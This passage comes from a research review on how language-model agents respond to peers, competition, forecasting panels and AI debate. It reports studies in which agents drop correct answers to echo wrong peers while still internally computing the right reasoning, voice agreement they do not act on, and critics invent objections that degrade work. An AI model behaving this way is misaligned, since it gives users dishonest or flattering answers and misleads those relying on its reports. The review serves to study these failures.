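The test of job titles is harder to explain as learning. Some peers had labels such as "team leader", and they all disagreed with the unlabelled ones. Raising the number of labelled peers from one to five increased the share of models that moved to their answer by about 30 percentage points when the answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. The models could have reworked the question, but if they did, it hardly affected whom they followed. Asking them to reason step by step made them harder to mislead and also harder to correct.

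### What remains after an agent gives in

An agent that changes its answer may have changed its view or only its reply. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside four open models to tell which had happened. They used questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer Madrid, a model has to identify the country as Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After the model had answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

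At that moment, Ni and Zou examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer before producing its next word. They used the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words those numbers make the model more likely to produce. They checked whether the middle step ranked in the top 100 of more than 128,000 vocabulary entries, and compared it with an unrelated entity.

In agents that had given in, the original middle step appeared there more often than the unrelated one. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer, the difference was at least 25 points in every model. The agents could therefore still work out "Spain" from the question while giving an answer that didn't fit it.

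Such a reading doesn't show that the agent secretly believes the answer is Madrid. Someone who says "Rome" to please a group may think of Spain, but so may someone who has become confused, simply because the question mentions a famous Spanish church. A low reading is also hard to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer regardless of what they believed, the middle step almost disappeared in three of the models, though the order gave them no reason to change their minds.

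Ni and Zou artificially strengthened the middle step to test whether it could still affect the answer. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated entity instead. It had no effect in Gemma or Llama. At least some agents in the two Qwen models therefore seem to have kept a usable route to the right answer while agreeing with the wrong one.

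Ni and Zou also found that an agent's view of its own earlier answer can greatly affect whether it adopts its peers' wrong answer. The table gives the share of agents that did so, on questions the model could answer correctly alone.

| Model | Own answer visible | Own answer hidden | No earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
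| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

The last column is closest to a chain, where an agent reads its predecessors' answers before giving its own. Three of the four models gave in more often there than when they could see an answer of their own. Similarly, GPT-4.1 resisted its rival only after committing to a verdict. Llama did the opposite, however, and Ni and Zou describe this comparison as exploratory. Still, the low rate of 8% is a poor guide to how Qwen3.5-4B would behave as the fourth agent in a chain.

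Agents can also express agreement without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had newer models, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, debate 50 political and social questions in a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. Depending on the group, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet their final choice matched their first in at least 92% of comparisons. Because these were questions of opinion, the results can't show whether the models were right to keep their answers, but a user who read the friendly debates would think the models had persuaded each other far more often than they had.

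### When agreement is evidence

How much B's agreement is worth depends on how often B would have agreed with a wrong answer. Suppose A says no to the lease question, and B would read the lease correctly two times in three if it were alone. Let b be the chance that B drops a wrong reading after seeing a right answer, and h the chance that B drops a right reading after seeing a wrong one. If no is correct, B says no with probability 2/3 + b/3. If yes is correct, B says no with probability 1/3 + 2h/3. B's agreement therefore multiplies the odds in favour of no by

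(2/3 + b/3) / (1/3 + 2h/3) = (2 + b) / (1 + 2h)

If A is also right two times in three and errs independently of B, B's own chance of being right becomes 2/3 + 2(b − h)/9. The table applies both formulas to rates from the experiments above. Those experiments used different questions and numbers of peers, so the table's results are only illustrations.

| How B responds to A | Corrected (b) | Misled (h) | B is right | B's agreement multiplies the odds by |
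|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores A | 0% | 0% | 67% | 2.0 |
| Like Qwen-7B reading GPT-OSS on mathematics | 60% | 6% | 79% | 2.3 |
| Like GPT-4o reading its peers' reasoning | 40% | 32% | 69% | 1.5 |
| Like Qu and colleagues' models reading bare answers | 52% | 63% | 64% | 1.1 |
| Always copies A | 100% | 100% | 67% | 1.0 |

B gives better answers than it would alone whenever b is greater than h, but its agreement is worth more than a blind vote only if b is more than four times h. An agent like GPT-4o falls in between. It learns a little from A, but the tenant should give its agreement less weight than if it had never seen A's answer. The required ratio rises steeply with accuracy. If A and B were each right 90% of the time, b would have to be more than 81 times h, because B would have many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

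Ideally, B would accept corrections and reject all other changes to its answer. Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that this requires B to know whether its first answer was right, since a change is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. Hu measured how well signals such as a model's stated confidence or its activations separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the best signals ranked the right one higher 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the test, compared with 50% for guessing.

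On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the late consensus in Hu's groups mainly reflected whether most agents had started out right. Groups that started mostly right ended on the right answer in 71% to 100% of cases. Those that started mostly wrong did so in 0% to 32%, and increasing the number of agents from 6 to 24 didn't help.

B can do better if it has a way to test A's answer. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied data cleaning in which one model did the work and another criticised it. In all four model families, criticism made the work worse, by 1.6 to 15.5 points, because the first model accepted objections the critic had made up. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points when a separate critic could run code and the first model changed its work only in response to evidence. Letting a model check its own work with the same tools failed.

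If C agrees with B that the tenant can leave and both cite the same break clause, the tenant can check whether the lease contains it, much as a programmer can check code by running it. But if C agrees only because B's explanation sounded right, the tenant still has little more than B's opinion.

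## Whether language models take distinct positions when winning pays

In most of the experiments on copying and learning, agents had nothing to gain by answering differently from the others. A prize that agents must split when they give the same answer should change this. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, worked out how much the answers of people who use the same AI tool should differ when they compete for such a prize, and tested the prediction by having language models play a word game.

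### Sharing the value of an answer

In Raghavan's model, several producers each use an AI tool to make one item, such as a slogan, without seeing what the others make. Each possible item has a value d. If C producers make the same item, each of them receives

d / C^γ

where γ sets the penalty for duplication. When γ is 0 there is no penalty, and when it is 1 the producers split the value equally. As γ grows without limit, only a unique item earns anything.

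Suppose two producers choose between an item worth 3 and an item worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same one. A producer with no rival would always choose the first item. But if both did so, each would get 1.5, and either could get 2 by switching. If each chooses the first item with probability p, the two items pay equally well when

3 × (1 − p/2) = 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2)

This gives p = 0.8. Each producer then chooses the better item 80% of the time and earns 1.8 on average.

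Raghavan proves that, in general, choices become more varied as the number of producers or the penalty for duplication increases. They still vary less than would be best for the group. In the example, the different items produced have a total value of 3.6 on average, which would rise to 3.8 if each producer chose the better item only 60% of the time. Competing producers always achieve at least half of the best possible total.

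Asking the producers in sequence would do better than either. If the second producer could see that the first had taken the item worth 3, it would choose the other and earn 2 instead of 1.5. The pair would always produce both items, worth 5 in total, if the second producer responded to the incentive.

This variety helps a user who wants several slogans, but it doesn't help the tenant. The lease question has only one right answer, so an agent that avoids repeating it has to give a wrong one.

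### Who does the differentiating

In Scattergories, players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and they score only if nobody else gives the same answer. For a fish beginning with S, "salmon" is valid, but "snapper" may be better because fewer players will think of it. Raghavan simulated the game with six small open models, 25 pairs of letters and categories, and up to 15 players. In the main results, though, players who gave the same valid answer split the point.

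Each player's main choice was its model's temperature, which controls how random the output is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word or word fragment. Higher temperatures produce more varied answers but also more invalid ones. Raghavan sampled 2,000 answers for every combination of model, temperature and question, and calculated the temperature at which no player would gain by switching to another. Where such a temperature existed, it rose with the number of players, as the theory predicts.

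Competition also changed which model did best. With one player, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 68%. With more players, Phi-3.5 scored higher because it could produce many different valid answers at high temperatures. Much of the extra variety in Llama's answers came from wrong ones. When players could choose between the two models, most chose Phi-3.5 in the larger games.

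The models themselves did not decide to stand out in these games. The researcher's calculation set the temperature, much as a company might tune a product, and no model saw its rivals' answers. The same is true of Raghavan's second experiment, in which producers competed to match a target app icon. The images became more varied as producers were added, because the calculation spread the producers over four different image generators.

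In the closest test of the models' own behaviour, Raghavan wrote ten more prompts, some asking for creative answers that nobody else would think of, and ran all 11 at three temperatures. Each model's ranking of possible answers, from most to least likely, changed little. The rankings differed so much more between models that a standard clustering program grouped all of them correctly by model.

This suggests that an operator who wants different answers will get further by using different models than by asking one model to be original. Asking for originality may still have had an effect, because a prompt can make rare answers more common without changing their order.

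### Rewards for differing from an unseen partner

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) had pairs of language models answer questions on 12 topics with no incentive, with a reward for matching, and with a reward for diverging. Without an incentive, even two different models matched at a rate well above the human rate of 14%. Pairs that gave similar answers without an incentive also tended to give similar answers under both rewards. This result compares pairs with one another, so the reward for diverging may still have reduced matches overall, but it didn't remove the similarity that the models started with.

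*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports a similar failure when a model plays against a copy of itself. In some of its games, the two players do best by choosing different actions, but the copies were more likely to choose the same one. The paper attributes this to symmetry, since both copies have the same information and reason in the same way, and they have no way to decide who should take which action. Copies that always reach the same conclusion will choose the same action every time, which would happen only half the time if each player tossed a coin to choose between two actions.

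If the agents answered in turn, this obstacle would disappear, because the second agent could see the first agent's action and choose the other one. So these failures are weak evidence about what an agent would do in a chain.

### A contest that rewards imitation

*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) simulated competitions in which each agent wrote a document and tried to get it to the top of the search results for a query. Between rounds, the agents saw some of the recent documents, including their rivals', and those documents' rankings, but not the ranking rule. They then revised their own documents. Each competition covered 30 queries, with 30 rounds for each query. Four or five agents competed at a time, all copies of one small model with different personas, such as a student or an editor.

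The agents' documents grew more alike. Each round's winning document increasingly resembled the previous round's winner, even when different agents had written the two. The top two documents in each round also became more similar. Among five agents built on Gemma 2, the average number of distinct documents fell to about 2.5.

Agents built on Llama 3.1 produced documents that were more similar overall than those of students in an earlier competition, but they were only slightly more likely to produce identical ones. Over the first seven rounds, groups of four students had an average of 3.8 distinct documents, while the two groups of agents had 3.75 and 3.6.

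Imitation was sensible here because the ranking rule scored how well each document matched the query, with no penalty for resembling another document. Past winners were also the only clue to what ranked well, and a slightly improved copy of a winning document could beat the original. The last bidder on *The Price Is Right* uses a similar strategy when bidding one dollar more than a rival.

A prize for winning therefore isn't enough to produce variety. Duplicating an answer lowers its value in Scattergories, but can be the best way to win in a search ranking. If a judge picks the most convincing of three answers to the lease question, C's best strategy may be to repeat A's answer and explain it better.

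It is harder to tell how much of the similarity came from imitation. The agents in each game were copies of one model, and their instructions told them to stay close to their original document, so they might have converged without reading each other's work. Every agent saw past rankings, so the games offer no comparison with agents that didn't. When Mordo and colleagues told the agents in one competition not to copy, more documents stayed distinct, which suggests that some of the similarity came from copying. The winning documents also tended to get lower grades for quality and relevance, possibly because the instruction kept agents from using what had worked.

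### What the judge counts

Public leaderboards often rank language models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which users prefer a model's answer to a rival's. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows that this measure can lead developers to build models with similar strengths.

In their main model, a developer has a fixed amount of quality to spread over several tasks. Users usually pick the better answer but make more mistakes when two answers are close. In one example, an existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks, and a new developer has 12 points to allocate. If the new model has quality v on a task, users pick it with probability

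e^v / (e^v + e^5)

Donahue and Raghavan propose replacing the win rate with a weighted win rate, which multiplies an answer's quality by its chance of being picked. The table shows both measures for the example, along with the average quality that users receive.

| New model's quality on the two tasks | Win rate | Weighted win rate | Average quality users receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 4.4 | 5.7 |
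| 12 and 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 8.5 |

The win rate favours the balanced model because extra quality gains nothing once a model is almost certain to win a task. The weighted win rate favours the specialist. The specialist is also better for users because they can get excellent answers to one task from it and decent answers to the other from the old model. But the plain win rate doesn't always favour balance. If the new developer had only 8 points, it would win 27% of the time by dividing them equally and 48% by putting them all into one task.

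A person who asks several agents for help can similarly either pick a favourite answer or score how useful each one is. Scoring rewards an agent for doing something very well that the others do badly. But the person has to be able to judge quality, and the tenant can't reliably score an interpretation of the lease without knowing what the lease allows.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, find that competing for the same leaderboard can make developers more alike in some ways but not in others. In their model, developers decide how much to invest in each capability to maximise their win rate minus the cost of investing. If all developers turn investment into capabilities in the same way, they can all end up with the same strengths. But if each of two developers is four times as productive as the other at a different capability, each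 may invest only in the capability it is better at.

Different production methods don't guarantee different models, though. In one of their examples, the leaderboard gives one capability 65% of the weight, and two very different developers end up with almost identical profiles.

Raman and colleagues then examined data from LM Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers, and OpenRouter, which offers access to many models. Developers improved most in the categories where they lagged, and the top of the leaderboard became more crowded. The shared ranking therefore seems to have made developers more alike in overall performance, though they kept their particular strengths and usage spread across more developers. The data reflect decisions companies made over months, so they show what a scoring rule encourages but not how an agent responds to one within a conversation.

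### Knowing the right position and choosing it

Even if a distinct answer would win, an agent has to work out which one. In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) gave two small language models eight questions about a version of Hotelling's model in which two cafés choose their locations and prices. GPT-5-mini reasons at length before answering, but GPT-4.1-mini doesn't.

On three of the questions, an AI judge recorded separately whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it applied the principle correctly. GPT-4.1-mini identified the principle in 30% of its answers and applied it correctly in none. GPT-5-mini identified it in 37% and applied it correctly in 19%.

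Singh then told the models to state the principles, make predictions from them, and only then decide. GPT-5-mini's rates of identifying the principle and applying it correctly both became 26%, which Singh describes as fully closing the gap. However, each condition had 27 answers, so GPT-5-mini applied the principle correctly two more times than before and identified it three fewer times.

These three questions asked the models to infer facts such as a rival's costs, not to choose a position. Another question came closer, asking where a second café should open and whether the first could have chosen a location that would keep the second out. It was the hardest of the eight for GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 2.5 out of 10, and the second hardest for GPT-5-mini, which scored 4.6. The first agent in a chain faces a similar problem. Singh didn't test the last agent's easier task.

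*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tournament, held in late 2025, in which language models also did poorly at anticipating rivals. More than 200 people and several popular models each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, without seeing anyone else's plan. In each match, the player who sent more trips to a state won it, and the player with more states won the match. When one plan from each model was added to the tournament, people took all ten top places. The models' plans were simpler and more stereotyped than people's.

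Success depended on guessing what others would do. Seven of the ten best plans in the people-only tournament sent exactly 21 trips to at least one state, just enough to beat a rival who divided the 100 trips equally among five states. The models might have done better if they had seen their rivals' plans, because they would have had less to guess.

Rules can also require variety directly, as when an operator assigns two debaters opposite sides. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), models wrote questions for one another about what a piece of code would output. Each new question had to differ by a set amount from all of that model's earlier questions. The prompt offered a point for a valid question and a point for every correct answer. The researchers hoped this would encourage models to write questions that they could answer and their rivals couldn't.

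The rules of such a game disqualify repetition, so variety is poor evidence of strategy. To test whether models could exploit what they knew about rivals, Gould and colleagues gave four models five levels of access to past questions and scores, from none to the full history. The final ranking hardly changed across the five levels.

There were some signs of adaptation in a larger game with six models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 wrote questions that their rivals found increasingly difficult. Four of the six models also did best on their own questions, counting only questions that the model that wrote them could answer. But this count leaves out the questions that a model wrote and then failed, which raises its score on its own questions, so the result exaggerates how well the models targeted their rivals' weaknesses.

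### An experiment that would decide

No published experiment appears to vary both whether agents see earlier answers and what kind of prize they can win. Scattergories players could not see each other's answers, whereas every agent in the ranking competitions saw its rivals' work. The human experiment with Jane and Jill varied the number of winners, but everyone guessed at the same time.

A suitable experiment could use three agents, A, B and C, and multiple-choice questions with known answers. The researchers would choose questions on which A and B give the same answer, which would be right for half the questions and wrong for the other half. C would answer either without seeing the others' responses or after reading their answers and reasons. In separate runs, the researchers would reward C for being right, reward C for agreeing with A and B, or give a single prize to an agent chosen at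 random from those with the right answer.

The baseline would be C's answers when it can't see the earlier ones and is rewarded for being right. The table shows each view's simplest prediction, assuming that a contest doesn't change the tendency to copy or learn.

| What C sees | What earns the reward | Copying | Differentiation | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Being right | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
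| Nothing | Agreeing | More obvious answers | More obvious answers | More obvious answers |
| Nothing | Being the sole winner | Baseline | More unusual answers | Baseline |
| A's and B's answers | Being right | Agrees more, whether A and B are right or wrong | Baseline | Agrees more, but only when A and B are right |
| A's and B's answers | Agreeing | Agrees almost always | Agrees almost always | Agrees almost always |
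| A's and B's answers | Being the sole winner | Agrees more, whether A and B are right or wrong | Agrees less, whether A and B are right or wrong | Agrees more, but only when A and B are right |

The last row separates all three views. The two rows about agreeing don't, but they would show whether the agents respond to rewards at all. Wynn and colleagues' debates suggest that agents may not respond to a reward that exists only in the prompt, so the researchers should also test agents trained on each reward.

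If C disagreed more when competing for a single prize, it might be reasoning about the contest or just contradicting whoever answered before it. Giving the agents yes-or-no questions and evidence of known reliability would help show which. If A and B both say no, and C knows that they honestly reported their own evidence, the odds worked out earlier for the lease contest apply. An agent that reasons about the contest would say yes when each agent's evidence is right 55% of the time, follow its own evidence at 67%, and say no at 90%. An agent that contradicts its predecessors out of habit would say yes at all three levels.

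## Forecasting panels

Researchers can compare years of ordinary forecasts with what happened and measure whether the forecasters moved their forecasts towards the consensus, exaggerated their differences from it or reported what they believed. Human forecasters already compete for attention and have reputations to protect, so researchers don't have to plant wrong answers or invent a prize.

### What errors reveal about motives

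The usual test checks whether forecasts are correlated with their errors, where the error is the forecast minus the outcome. An honest forecast is uncorrelated with its error. If a forecaster's high forecasts were usually too high, lowering them would have made them more accurate, so they can't have been the best available estimates. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that exaggeration makes the correlation positive and that shading towards shared knowledge makes it negative.

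In the growth example, shared knowledge points to 2%, and each forecaster has a private signal that is just as precise. Growth averages 3% when the signal is 4%, and 1% when the signal is 0%. The table gives the forecast under each motive, with its average error in brackets.

| Private signal | Average growth that follows | Honest | Competing in a contest | Shading for reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
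| 4% | 3% | 3% (0) | 3.24% (+0.24) | 2.5% (−0.5) |
| 0% | 1% | 1% (0) | 0.76% (−0.24) | 1.5% (+0.5) |

The competing forecaster's high forecast is too high and the low one too low, while the shading forecaster makes the opposite mistakes. Over many forecasts, the correlation would be 0 for honest forecasters, 0.23 for competing ones and −0.45 for shading ones.

Simpler tests can mislead. In a year when growth reaches 4%, honest forecasters who give half the weight to the shared figure of 2% predict 3% on average. They all look too timid, and Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the press often mistakes this for herding. Marinovic and colleagues point out that a narrow range of forecasts doesn't prove herding either. Suppose growth typically differs from the shared figure by one point, and private signals typically miss it by two. Honest forecasts would then differ from their average by only about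 0.4 points but miss actual growth by about 0.9.

The correlation test can't detect the coarse "high" or "low" reports that forecasters may send once evaluators expect shading, because those reports are uncorrelated with their own errors. It also can't distinguish competition from overconfidence.

For yes-or-no questions, the same idea becomes a test of calibration. Events that a forecaster gives a 90% chance should happen about 90% of the time. If the forecaster exaggerates, those events happen less than 90% of the time, and events given a 10% chance happen more than 10% of the time.

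### Financial analysts

Ottaviani and Sørensen cite work by Zitzewitz and by Bernhardt and colleagues in which analysts' errors had a strong positive correlation with their forecasts. The analysts were therefore exaggerating, despite their reputation for following the crowd.

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, tested for herding using only the direction of analysts' errors. An honest analyst's forecast should be too high half the time, whether the analyst's own information points above or below the consensus. They found instead that analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information. The test allows for optimism shared by all analysts and for industry-wide shocks. This matters because an unforeseen recession can make every forecast too high at once, whatever the forecasters' motives.

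Other evidence is mixed. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which less experienced analysts herded more, as they might if they still had a reputation to earn. In another study, share prices reacted more to recommendations further from the consensus. That would make sense if analysts herded and only strong evidence made them break away.

Analysts also respond directly to one another's earnings forecasts. Cohn and Juergens (2014) estimated that when one analyst's new forecast is a cent above another's latest, the other revises upwards by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. This estimate doesn't contradict the evidence of exaggeration, because an analyst can learn from a colleague's forecast and still give too much weight to their own information. Cohn and Juergens found no support for career concerns as a cause of either herding or its opposite.

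### Hiding the forecasts on Estimize

We can't tell from the analysts' records what they would have forecast without seeing each other's work. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, compared forecasts made with and without seeing other people's on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share one after another. Until November 2015, each company's page showed the current average and all the individual forecasts, and the site's logs recorded who had opened the page before forecasting.

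The logs covered 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements. Forecasts by users who had opened the page were 0.73 cents closer to actual earnings than other forecasts for the same announcement. Adjusting for differences between users reduced the gap to 0.27 cents.

However, the average of the forecasts became less accurate. Da and Huang estimate that it would be 3.8 cents further from actual earnings if every user had opened the page than if none had. That is a large difference, since the average was typically off by three cents. The estimate is an extrapolation, because about 36% of forecasts for a typical announcement came from users who had opened the page.

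An identity explains how both results can be true:

squared error of the average = average squared error − diversity

Diversity is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. Suppose a company will earn 50 cents a share, and two users who can't see each other's forecasts say 44 and 58. Their average is 51, one cent too high, because their errors nearly cancel. If the second user sees the 44 and moves halfway towards it, to 51, that user's error falls from eight cents to one. But the average is now 47.5, which is 2.5 cents too low. The average squared error falls from 50 to 18.5, but diversity falls further, from 49 to 12.25.

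This can happen even when everyone uses the earlier forecasts perfectly. Da and Huang's 2015 draft describes a chain in which each forecaster reports the average of all the private signals so far. With ten equally good, independent signals, the forecasters' average squared error is 29% of what it would be if each reported only their own signal. But the average of the ten forecasts has 1.7 times the squared error of the average of ten blind forecasts, because the first forecaster's signal influences all ten forecasts and gets 29% of the total weight, while the last forecaster's gets 1%.

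In this ideal chain, the tenth forecast is as accurate as the blind average, so a reader should use it and ignore the other nine. Real forecasters are unlikely to combine the evidence this well.

Estimize users also had a reason to exaggerate. The site awarded points for beating Wall Street's consensus, with disproportionately large rewards for bold forecasts that were right and large penalties for those that were wrong. By Da and Huang's measure, users who had opened the page gave their own information about 18% more weight than they should have. The figure was 74% for users who hadn't, though they could hardly have given the right weight to an average they hadn't seen. Seeing other forecasts made users herd by drawing their forecasts closer together, but they still exaggerated compared with an ideal forecaster.

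Users who opened the page may have been the ones with little information of their own. To rule this out, Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. They let randomly chosen users see Wall Street's consensus but not other users' forecasts. They paired each blind forecast with the one made closest in time by a user who could see everything, and kept the 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs.

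Individual blind forecasts were about 0.2 cents less accurate, but their average was more accurate for 62 of the 103 announcements. If the two methods were equally good, the blind average would be more accurate at least that often about 2% of the time, by a simple sign test. Da and Huang report a much smaller probability.

Forecasts also varied about 11% less when users could see the others. But in a small set of announcements with fewer than 15 forecasters, forecasts could vary more when users saw the others than when they didn't. Da and Huang suggest that users may position themselves strategically when they have few rivals. Panels of AI agents are usually that small, so seeing earlier forecasts might make competing agents' answers more varied.

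In a pilot covering 13 companies, users made a blind forecast, then saw the other forecasts and could revise. The blind average was significantly more accurate for ten companies, the revised average for two, and they tied for one. But most of the differences were half a cent or less, and the revised average was 2.9 cents more accurate for Gilead. That one difference roughly offset the blind average's gains, so the total errors of the two averages across the 13 companies were almost identical.

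Estimize began hiding forecasts from all users in November 2015. Its average forecast had beaten Wall Street's 56.7% of the time before March 2015, and it did so 64.1% of the time for the same companies in the year after the change. For companies with more than 30 forecasts, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. Other things may have changed over the same period, but the result agrees with the randomised experiment.

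Da and Huang also found that users relied less on their own information when the page included forecasts from influential users, whose work many others had viewed. These users were no more accurate than others. When their early forecasts were too optimistic, the final average tended to be too optimistic as well.

### Language models that read each other's forecasts

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, panels of three language models answered 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, then revised their forecasts after reading each other's forecasts and reasoning. Some panels combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others were three copies of one of these models.

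The researchers also used comments on Metaculus to write three pieces of background information for each question. Every model received all three pieces under shared information, while under distributed information each model received a different one, so the panel could benefit from pooling them.

The study scored each panel's median forecast by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes severely. For an event that happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.22, 50% scores 0.69, and 5% scores 3.0.

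| Panel | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The mixed panels improved by about 4%. A forecaster who always gave the true outcome a probability of 60.6% would have a log loss of 0.501, and raising that probability to 61.8% would lower the loss to 0.481. The gain is therefore equivalent to a little over one percentage point of probability on a typical question.

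Only the gain with shared information was statistically significant, and it would have narrowly missed the threshold if the researchers had corrected for running four tests. The gain with distributed information was slightly larger, but it varied so much between questions that it could easily be due to chance.

The mixed panels probably gained from reading a different model's reasoning rather than from reconsidering alone. Hao and colleagues found that models often change an answer just because someone asks again. But if reconsidering were enough to improve a forecast, the panels of copies should have improved too, and they did slightly worse. A panel that reconsidered without seeing other forecasts would have tested this more directly.

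The experiment couldn't show whether the models pooled their information, because the background pieces didn't significantly improve even their first forecasts. Forecast probabilities roughly matched how often events happened, and deliberation didn't consistently change this, so the calibration results also give no clear sign of shading or exaggeration.

The closest human comparison is the Estimize pilot, in which users also committed to a blind forecast before seeing other users' forecasts and revising their own. Revising barely changed the total error of the users' averages, while the mixed panels of models improved slightly. This may be because the models read each other's reasons, but the panels and questions were also very different.

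### Forecasting with a market price in view

AI forecasters often see a crowd's forecast instead of other agents' answers. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI and human forecasters, takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For those questions, it shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecast is due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens corresponds to roughly a 36% chance.

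In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by copying that price. The benchmark's baseline models had answered the same questions with and without the price. On the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The models benefited from seeing the crowd's forecast, but on average their changes to it lowered their score.

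Most other entrants didn't beat the market price either. Of 273 systems and human benchmarks on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster that copied the price would have. In a stricter test of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. That test overstates how many would have done better to copy. It used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was somewhat more accurate than the older price that forecasters had seen.

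Some highly ranked systems often gave almost the same forecast as the market. One was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove copying. Half the questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where two independent forecasters could easily agree. The systems may also have looked up a newer price, and their developers haven't said what information they used.

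The Estimize results suggest that forecasters can score well individually but add little as a group. If five bots all stay close to the same market price, for example, their average may add little information to that price. A user who then combines the average with the market price counts the market's evidence twice.

### Tournament prizes and the standing of bots

Metaculus' *FutureEval* programme runs tournaments where developers' bots compete for a share of about $175,000 a year. The main tournament offers a $50,000 prize pool every four months, and a smaller one offers $1,000 every two weeks. Sharing the pool should encourage less exaggeration than a single prize would, though this depends on how much more the top bots receive.

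One bold forecast that comes true can win a contest with a single question, but it counts for much less over hundreds. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. The prizes go to the developers, so any exaggeration would probably come from how they build and adjust their bots, unless they tell the bots about the contest.

The best bots now forecast about as well as professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten Metaculus professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot.

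Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of the best ten, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Choosing good members therefore mattered more than having many. But Metaculus chose the spring team from the bots that finished highest, so a user who has to choose before the results are in may pick a weaker team.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for the different questions.

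The top system, from Cassi AI, is a kind of panel in which several models produce forecasts and another model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability. This resembles the arrangement that helped the mixed panels. But the system also searches for current information and breaks questions into smaller ones, so its ranking doesn't show how much the panel contributes.

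## Two debaters before a judge: speaking first, speaking second and choosing a side

Researchers can score a forecast once they know what happened. Many answers are never checked this way, and sometimes the person asking can't follow the reasoning well enough to check an answer. Debate is meant for these cases, where the judge knows less than either debater.

### Debate as a way to supervise AI

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't judge directly. Two agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person picks the winner. Training rewards each agent for winning, and only one can win. After training, an agent can answer questions without a debate.

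The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose A tells the tenant that the lease can't be ended before twelve months. The tenant might believe this and never look for the break clause, but B can win by quoting it. If A replies that the clause applies only after nine months, B can quote the line that gives the date. The argument narrows until a single sentence of the lease decides it.

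Irving and colleagues show how far this narrowing could go with an arithmetic example. A states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, which is more than the judge can count. A must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so B points to that half and A has to split it again. After 20 steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime.

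In complexity theory, a judge who can only check a finished proof can handle problems in the class NP. If the judge could instead hear two perfect debaters, that would extend to PSPACE, which contains NP and is thought to be much larger. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy, since real debaters are not perfect and a human judge may refuse to give up a false belief.

### Whether the second debater may agree

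The original rules allow both agents to give the same answer, and Irving and colleagues count it as an advantage that neither has to lie. They hoped training would lead both agents to tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

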